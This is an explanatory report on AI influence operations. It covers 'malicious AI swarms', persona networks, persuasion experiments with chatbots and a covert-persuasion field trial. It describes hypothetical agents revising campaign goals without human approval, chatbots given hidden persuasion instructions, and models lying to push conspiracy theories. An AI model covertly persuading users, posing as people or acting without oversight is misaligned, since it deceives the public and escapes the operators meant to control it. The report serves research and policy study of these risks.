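# Whether AI systems can campaign, persuade and act at scale like a coordinated group of people, and why it concerns policymakers

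## What does it mean for AI to act like a coordinated group of people?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. Propaganda offices, intelligence services, political parties and private firms run such operations. For most of their history, these operations have needed people to write, translate and argue with strangers, and other people to tell them what to write. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, converse and follow instructions, can now do much of the writing. Whether AI can also do the rest of an organisation's work depends on what an organisation does that a person cannot.

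A coordinated group can do more than one propagandist has time for. Its members can work through the night and divide the labour, with one studying the audience, another making the pictures and a third paying the bills. Many members can express the same view, which matters because people may take agreement among strangers as a sign that a view is sound. Members can also learn from each other, so if one finds that a slogan doesn't work, the others can drop it by the next day. Sharing lessons this way takes a lot of work in a human organisation, which needs supervisors, reports and meetings to pass a lesson from one person to eighty others.

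### The human baseline

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election, is a useful comparison for AI systems. Much of what is publicly known about how it worked comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, which contains a grand jury's allegations rather than findings at trial. The grand jury alleged that the IRA employed hundreds of people for its online operations, and that a management group ran departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. It also alleged that by July 2016 more than 80 employees worked on the "translator project", which targeted the US population.

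By September 2016, the IRA was asking its main funder, Concord, for more than 73 million rubles a month, or over $1.25 million. That money paid for all of Project Lakhta, which also targeted audiences inside Russia and in several other countries. In a separate criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice stated that only some of Lakhta's activities targeted the United States. The $1.25 million is therefore an upper limit on the monthly cost of the American operation rather than an estimate of it.

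The daily work described in the indictment resembles that of a mid-sized marketing firm. "Specialists" worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had a list of US holidays. Managers tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience growth. They checked that posts looked authentic, advised on the mix of text, graphics and video, and decided which accounts should publish and which should only promote the others. Human organisations like this one adapt when someone reviews the results and tells others to improve. In September 2016, for example, a reviewer criticised the specialist behind a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for posting too little against Hillary Clinton.

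The IRA also did things it could not have done by posting alone. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Staff posing as American activists organised rallies in New York and Florida. They paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. After the election, they arranged two rallies in New York for about 12 November, one supporting Donald Trump and the other opposing him.

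The measured results of this effort were poor. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the IRA's 2016 Twitter content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this in part to the limits of human labour, including its cost, its pace and how slowly people test and refine their methods. The Washington Times (2018) described a former employee who burned out on 12-hour days with strict targets for posts and comments. A less alarming reading of the Twitter finding is that dozens of full-time staff failed to shift opinion measurably because they couldn't get persuadable people to look at their content, a problem that cheaper labour would not obviously solve. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that the IRA wanted to spread distrust as well, which a study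 of opinions and turnout may miss.

### From a language model to many agents

An LLM on its own produces an answer and stops. It keeps nothing between conversations unless other software stores it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Agents usually work in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as a web search or a message. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action.

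An agent's memory is mostly record-keeping. The program saves notes on what the agent has done and whom it has talked to, then adds the relevant ones to the model's input when they are needed. These notes help the agent keep up a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a writing style. For example, if the persona says in March that it has two daughters, the agent can keep that detail consistent in May.

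A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share information or divide work toward a goal. They may send each other messages or write to a common log. One agent may plan while the others carry out the plan, or there may be no planner.

These parts correspond roughly to roles and records at the IRA. The model is like the writer, the memory is like the specialist's file on each false identity, and the common log is like the metrics report. But somebody still has to obtain accounts, money and computers for the agents, and copies of one model may share blind spots that eighty employees would not all have. The comparison does suggest that savings could come from easier coordination, since a lesson written to a common log is available to every agent at once, without a meeting.

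### Four abilities that need separate evidence

The claim that AI can act like a coordinated group bundles together at least four abilities, and they can come apart.

Acting like a coordinated group of people involves four abilities. The first is persuading a person, which means changing what a particular individual thinks or does through conversation or tailored text. The second is posing as a crowd, where one operator runs many accounts that appear to belong to unconnected people. This is meant to fabricate consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. The third is coordinating without detailed orders, where agents take a broad objective, split it into tasks and adjust as they go. The fourth is acting beyond messaging, such as by hiring people, moving money or breaking into computers.

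A chatbot might be very persuasive while acting alone. An old-fashioned botnet, a set of automated accounts that repeat the same slogans, can crudely imitate a crowd but can't answer questions. Agents that divide up a programming job well may be very bad at persuading people. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) coordinated competently and got real people onto the streets, but its persuasive effect, at least on Twitter, was too small to detect.

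The kinds of evidence also differ. Researchers can test persuasion by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot or not, and they can study coordination in a simulated network with no human audience. A strong result of one kind is weak evidence about the others. The easiest mistake in arguments about AI propaganda is to treat a laboratory result on persuasion as evidence that a whole campaign would work.

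### What counts as a swarm

The dominant term in academic discussion is now "malicious AI swarm". Schroeder and colleagues, in a January 2026 article in *Science*, define it as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memory. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need minimal human oversight, and they can operate across platforms.

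AI systems that act like a coordinated group differ from the classic form of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Older networks relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. This made them cheap to run and fairly easy to spot, since large numbers of unrelated people rarely post the same sentence in the same minute.

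In October 2026 an overlapping group turned the idea into something that researchers could measure. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, drop the requirement that a swarm work across platforms, and ask only for "some degree of operational autonomy". They then name five dimensions:

- multiplicity, meaning several agents or personas rather than a single text generator
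- coordination around a shared campaign objective
- persistence of identity, memory or assigned role over time
- adaptation to users, platforms, opponents and events
- collective agency, the capacity to share out tasks and revise tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs

Each of these features is a matter of degree. They distinguish true swarms from AI-assisted content production and centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, which people often confuse with swarms. Neither the volume of output nor the use of AI-generated text defines a swarm.

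Three invented cases, all about a rise in bus fares in the same city, show where the lines fall.

A man who opposes the rise asks a chatbot for 50 posts and publishes them himself. This is AI-assisted content production, because he chose the aim, he decides what to publish, and the model has no part in what happens next. The AI does the same work whether he signs the posts with his own name or with 50 made-up names, but using made-up names is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people.

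A consultancy could run 1,000 accounts from a dashboard, each with its own name, job, neighbourhood and writing style. Each morning, an employee would type in the day's message, and software would rewrite it a thousand ways and publish the posts on a schedule. Although large and automated, this would still be a centrally managed network of personas, because the software wouldn't adapt the posts in response to replies and would depend on the employee for each new message.

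Finally, an operator instructs 40 agents to turn residents against the fare rise and gives them no further direction. The agents post about cost and get little response. One agent finds that complaints about late buses draw replies and records this in a common log, and the rest switch to lateness. Several move into neighbourhood groups. The agents then adopt a new intermediate aim of filling the public seats at the next council meeting. Nobody approved any of these steps. This is a swarm, even though it has one twenty-fifth as many accounts as the consultancy.

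Schroeder and colleagues, in the October paper, also divide AI-enabled influence into four levels. The consultancy and the man with the chatbot belong to the two lower levels. The third is adaptive multi-agent campaigning, where agents change messages or targets in response to engagement. The fourth is goal-revising swarms, whose agents also rewrite their intermediate objectives, as the 40 agents did with the council meeting. The paper treats this level as speculative. It also uses the word "swarm" only for this level, although agents that merely switched their message from cost to lateness would seem to meet its definition of a swarm, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same operation was one.

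The difference would also be hard for them to see from outside. The consultancy's posts and the agents' posts might look much alike. They differ in who made the decisions, and only the operator or the company whose model the operator used would have a record of that. Even with that record, the usual measures can fail to show the difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, assesses how much AI helped a wrongdoer in terms of speed, scale and depth, and the consultancy could gain on all three with an employee in charge throughout.

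As of October, Schroeder and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. A month earlier, The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* had summarised a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that released thousands of autonomous bots on social media. Both accounts could be true, because thousands of bots make a swarm only if they also adapt and divide the work among themselves.

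The October paper predicts that mixed operations will come before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts while models supply volume and translation. This is partly because models perform unevenly in many African languages, and a grammatical sentence can still sound wrong to a local reader. The same weakness makes platforms' automated systems worse at catching these operations, so it is not a reliable protection against them.

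### Deception, not scale

Lawful campaigns use the same tools, some of them at large scale. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, interviewed several firms that sell AI texting to American candidates. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, said in July that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages since the start of the year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said that 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more. A human almost always writes the opening message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies.

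Wisconsin Public Radio reported that before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts helped create a chatbot that texted undecided voters about the candidate Chris Taylor and introduced itself as "a virtual assistant". Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists use AI to simulate voters' attitudes and to scan millions of social media sites for shifts in opinion. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) gave this kind of work to a data analysis department. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, uses AI to text voters even though he told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that he was "personally pretty against AI".

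Some people in the campaign texting business object to automated persuasion even when it is labeled. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes it a lot better, but that it still defeats the original purpose of campaign texting. This objection differs from the one against the IRA, whose employees lied about who they were.

Platforms' rules on manipulation campaigns focus on deception. Nathaniel Gleicher, then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from authentic speakers. The problem is that the campaigns hide who is behind the content or fake its popularity. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, likewise makes false identities central to its definition of coordinated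 inauthentic behaviour and applies regardless of content or ideology. By this standard, the man who signs 50 posts with his own name has done nothing inauthentic. The case of the 40 agents would also be very different if each agent carried a label naming the campaign that ran it. In the January article, Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools which disclose what they are and impersonate no one might widen civic participation, for example among people who lack time or fluency in the language.

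A test that looks for false identities can miss coordination among real people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, which it calls "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's app sends each supporter an AI-written post in that supporter's own style, and the supporter publishes it from a real, verified account. One platform of this type, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Readers know who is posting but wrongly believe that the posters arrived at their words independently. Kunst and colleagues take seriously the defence that such apps let ordinary citizens pool their influence against already influential elites, much as phone bank volunteers do. They reply that a thousand individually worded posts conceal the organiser, whereas supporters holding identical signs at a rally are visibly organised.

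## How persuasive is AI in a single conversation?

Persuasion is the easiest part of a propaganda office's work to test, because a trial needs only volunteers and a chatbot. Researchers have run such trials with tens of thousands of people. They agree that a few minutes of conversation with a language model can change political opinions, often more than an advertisement does, but they disagree about why. The methods that change opinions most have not been the most effective at changing behaviour.

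### How the experiments work

A participant first rates agreement with a statement, for example that a city should cancel a rise in bus fares, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control conversation on a neutral subject, such as recycling. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and willingness to change their minds, so a difference between their final ratings should come from the persuasion. Researchers need the control group because ratings can drift even without persuasion. If the persuaded group goes from 45 to 58 and the control group from 45 to 47, the effect is the 13-point rise minus the 2-point drift, or 11 points.

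An average effect of 11 points on an opinion scale can mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. Many of those who moved will still be on the side where they started, so the figure doesn't mean that 11 people in 100 changed sides. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support a policy and report the difference in percentage points, which looks the same in a headline.

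### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, each of whom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

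The back-and-forth made the AI more persuasive. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved participants by about 9.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Across the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger.

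Hackenburg and colleagues then tried training models to persuade. Teaching a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. The other method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify, averaged 7.3 points without this method, and it added 2.3 points.

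Training increased persuasiveness most in a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported that the model's persuasive effect rose from roughly six points to nine, which fits the headline finding that training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. This made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same procedure, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. A company can restrict what its own models do, but it can't control how someone else trains a small model they have downloaded.

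Changing a model's instructions was an easier way to make it more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, or 27% more. Some techniques that are well regarded among psychologists did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and patient listening.

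Personalisation added only 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no version of it added more than one. This is evidence against the fear that individually targeted messages are especially persuasive, which has been common since 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it could target voters in this way. The researchers gave the models people's starting opinions, their reasons for holding them and, in some conditions, facts such as age and party. They didn't test what a model could do after months of conversations with someone, and half a point may still matter across millions of conversations.

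Combining the best model, training, instructions and personalisation produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### Information density and its cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. "Ridership fell by 8% after the last fare rise" would count as a claim, but "passengers deserve better" would not. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the experiments.

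The AI also tended to be less accurate when it made more claims. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. With every method combined, the AI made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. David Rand, one of the senior authors, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that this happens because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

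On this account, the errors are a by-product of persuasion and don't make it more effective. In one condition that supports this account, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

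AI can also argue effectively for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth, although a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. When instructed to give only accurate information, the models were far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one of them, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time.

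This fits with the finding that fabrication didn't help the Llama model. Most policy questions have enough true material on either side that fabrication adds little, but a model limited to true claims has little evidence to offer for a false conspiracy theory. If this explanation is right, requiring models to be accurate would limit hoaxes much more than one-sided political advocacy.

It is also not settled whether using more facts makes AI more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models the same fact-heavy instructions that had worked in Britain and found that they did not increase persuasion overall. The instructions appeared to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they cut GPT-5's persuasive effect nearly in half, from 20 percentage points to 11. In 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use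 of named sources and figures was not associated with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association.

Chen and colleagues covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They also rated how prominent the evidence was on a five-point scale rather than counting claims, so they didn't test information density directly. Their result is still evidence against assuming that using more facts makes every model more persuasive.

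### Choosing between candidates

People should be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate they have watched for years than about tuition rules, which many have never thought hard about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this harder case in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published at the same time as the *Science* paper. The American sample was 2,306 people, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and told participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

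*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in the two previous elections. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, but Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gave the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

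Familiarity may explain the gap, since almost all Americans must have had an opinion of Trump by 2024. The team also ran a trial in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the shift there reached double figures too (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

Facts mattered in these experiments too. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that a model forbidden to use facts may converse worse overall, which would exaggerate how much the facts contributed. The researchers also told the chatbots to stay truthful, and most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more false claims.

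A four-point shift rarely changed how an American planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their own. In her commentary on the two papers, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), she called AI effectively "although not extraordinarily" persuasive. That seems to describe the American result fairly but may understate the Canadian and Polish ones.

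### Against advertisements and experts

The *Nature* paper's comparison with advertising relied on other people's experiments, with different participants at different times. Chen and colleagues tested video and chatbot persuasion in the same trial. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others chatted with one of four AI models making the same case. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

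On the issue of the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The video failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking an estimate from an earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two samples.

A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models without an advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and, at 11.8 points, Grok 4. The margins of error on these pooled figures overlap, but the order was much the same in both experiments. All four companies' models were more persuasive than the video had been. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than human campaign material.

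The trial compared the video and the chatbot as a campaign would use them. The video ran for a minute at most, while the typical conversation took seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the results don't show that AI makes a better argument than an advertising agency.

A fairer test compares the chatbot with a person holding the same kind of conversation. Experiments of this kind between 2023 and 2025 had found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, according to a meta-analysis summarised in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against more skilled persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive, and hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues,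 did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another round, the researchers brought in professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Participants didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
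| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. No human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

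The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had been producing 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that its advantage comes from the quantity of what it says, but it doesn't show that the number of facts is responsible, because short, slow replies differ from long, fast ones in other ways too.

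Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human than the fast one. In a covert operation, an agent posing as an ordinary person can't answer every message instantly with 300 words of statistics, so it would probably lose much of the unrestricted AI's advantage. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and its operator could run many copies.

### Opinions and actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, give money or turn up. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly by having AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive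 updates and submitted the form.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, a conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The second, in March 2026, used some newer models and a different set of persuasive strategies, and the increase was 19.7 points. People also gave more of their study payment to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about eight pence.

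The researchers then asked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are based on very few data points, and a correlation of 0.18 across only eight strategies is compatible with a strong link or none.

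Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to collect signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every technique raised it by 23.7. Even the worst strategy worked, so having the conversation mattered more than which strategy the model used.

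Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. Someone who moves from 20 to 40 on the scale has changed their mind considerably but still has no reason to sign, whereas someone already at 85 may sign simply because they are asked. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions hadn't changed merely because they had little room left to rise on the scale, and concluded that this wasn't the explanation.

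Converting opponents and mobilising supporters are different tasks, and most of the evidence on AI persuasion is about converting opponents. The chatbots in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. But the experiments measured how people rated candidates, which is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could get a lukewarm supporter to vote. An operation trying to affect a close election might care more about turnout, and a chatbot that is mediocre at changing minds could still help with that.

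In a second test of behaviour, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and it is easier to give away part of a £1 bonus than to commit to a monthly direct debit.

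### How long the effects last, and who was listening

Most of these figures describe opinions a few minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month.

The effects had mostly faded by the longest follow-up. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people who had talked about policy with either the AI or a human five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

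Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that is still present after ten months, but by then the effect is a seventh of its original size. Anyone hoping to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them. These experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

The participants are also an unusual audience. The *Science* experiments, the petition study, the contest with the debaters and the comparison with advertisements all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The British studies paid about £12 an hour. Participants in the *Science* experiments could have left after two turns and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. Still, they had chosen to take a survey, which most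 voters have not done. Waldron reports Rand's own caution that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. Field trials would need to test whether people will do so without being paid.

In these experiments, one persuader also had the participant's attention for several minutes with nobody arguing for the other side. Voters in an election hear opposing messages and can ignore all of them. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out, but a trial with a single chatbot can't measure that.

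Finally, the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so a friend might compete better with the AI as a persuader than a debating champion did. Familiarity could also help an AI persona that spends months becoming a known member of an online group, but a 14-minute chat with a stranger doesn't show how much trust such a persona could build.

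## Does AI persuasion work outside paid experiments?

A political message has to reach people before it can change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating these steps, which he called receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have a political conversation, so they measure only the second. In ordinary life, someone can use a chatbot every day for recipes and spreadsheets without giving it a reason to mention politics.

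### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much more subtle. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtle influence would work.

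They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT, which ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person whether or not they work.
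- 1,106 people, the control group, used the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to mention UBI briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers picked UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, since many Americans have no firm opinion about it and it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

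After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by about a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale that participants used. The single open conversation moved them by about half a point, about ten times as much. The effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary, which researchers use to compare effects across studies with different scales.

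The researchers also treated one question, about a UBI of $1,500 a month, like a ballot measure, counting support as a yes and any other answer as a no. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points toward the side the chatbot argued for, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 17 to 25 points. The covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, with an interval of -1.6 to 3.7 points, so their effect on the vote is indistinguishable from zero. The figure of 0.034 combines three questions and is more precise. It probably reflects a real effect, though it only just passed the statistical test the researchers had registered in advance.

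### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across the chatbot's argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. This helped, but by the end the chatbot had still never mentioned UBI in conversation with 40% of the group.

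The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, because people mostly talked about other things. Economic problems, which gave it a natural opening, came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. A chatbot instructed to argue about immigration or abortion would have had even fewer openings, because immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

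Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who encountered the argument because of the hidden instruction, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Repeating the argument didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

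The most likely reason is that a passing mention is a weak argument. The sentences about UBI totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the survey experiments suggest that AI persuades largely by saying a lot. The effect may also fade quickly. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. But their own behaviour put them in that group, so they may have differed from the others in ways that could explain the larger effect.

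The models were much more persuasive in a separate paid experiment, where one conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with the DeepSeek model and 0.82 with Anthropic's Claude.

People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use it, so this is weak evidence of what ordinary customers would do. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting larger effects would have to make its case more openly or more often, and that the effort would then be easier to catch.

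### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment covered one issue, paid people to use the chatbot and tried one style of instruction. Some of these choices probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be elsewhere. People are harder to persuade on a polarised issue than on UBI, and unpaid users might have fewer conversations where the subject could come up.

Other choices in the study's design could have made the chatbot look less persuasive. The researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, or slant the sources it searches. A company could also try to influence users for years, and assistants that handle users' email or shopping might have more opportunities to persuade them than a chatbot does. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded. The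 researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

A provider might also push a general left-wing or right-wing slant instead of a single policy. This would create many more opportunities to persuade users, since the slant could affect answers about taxes, crime or history. Outsiders would also have more chances to detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions at different times and comparing the answers.

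### The Reddit experiment

A chatbot has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject, but someone running false personas on social media can go where people are already arguing. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to dispute, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view or makes them reconsider it.

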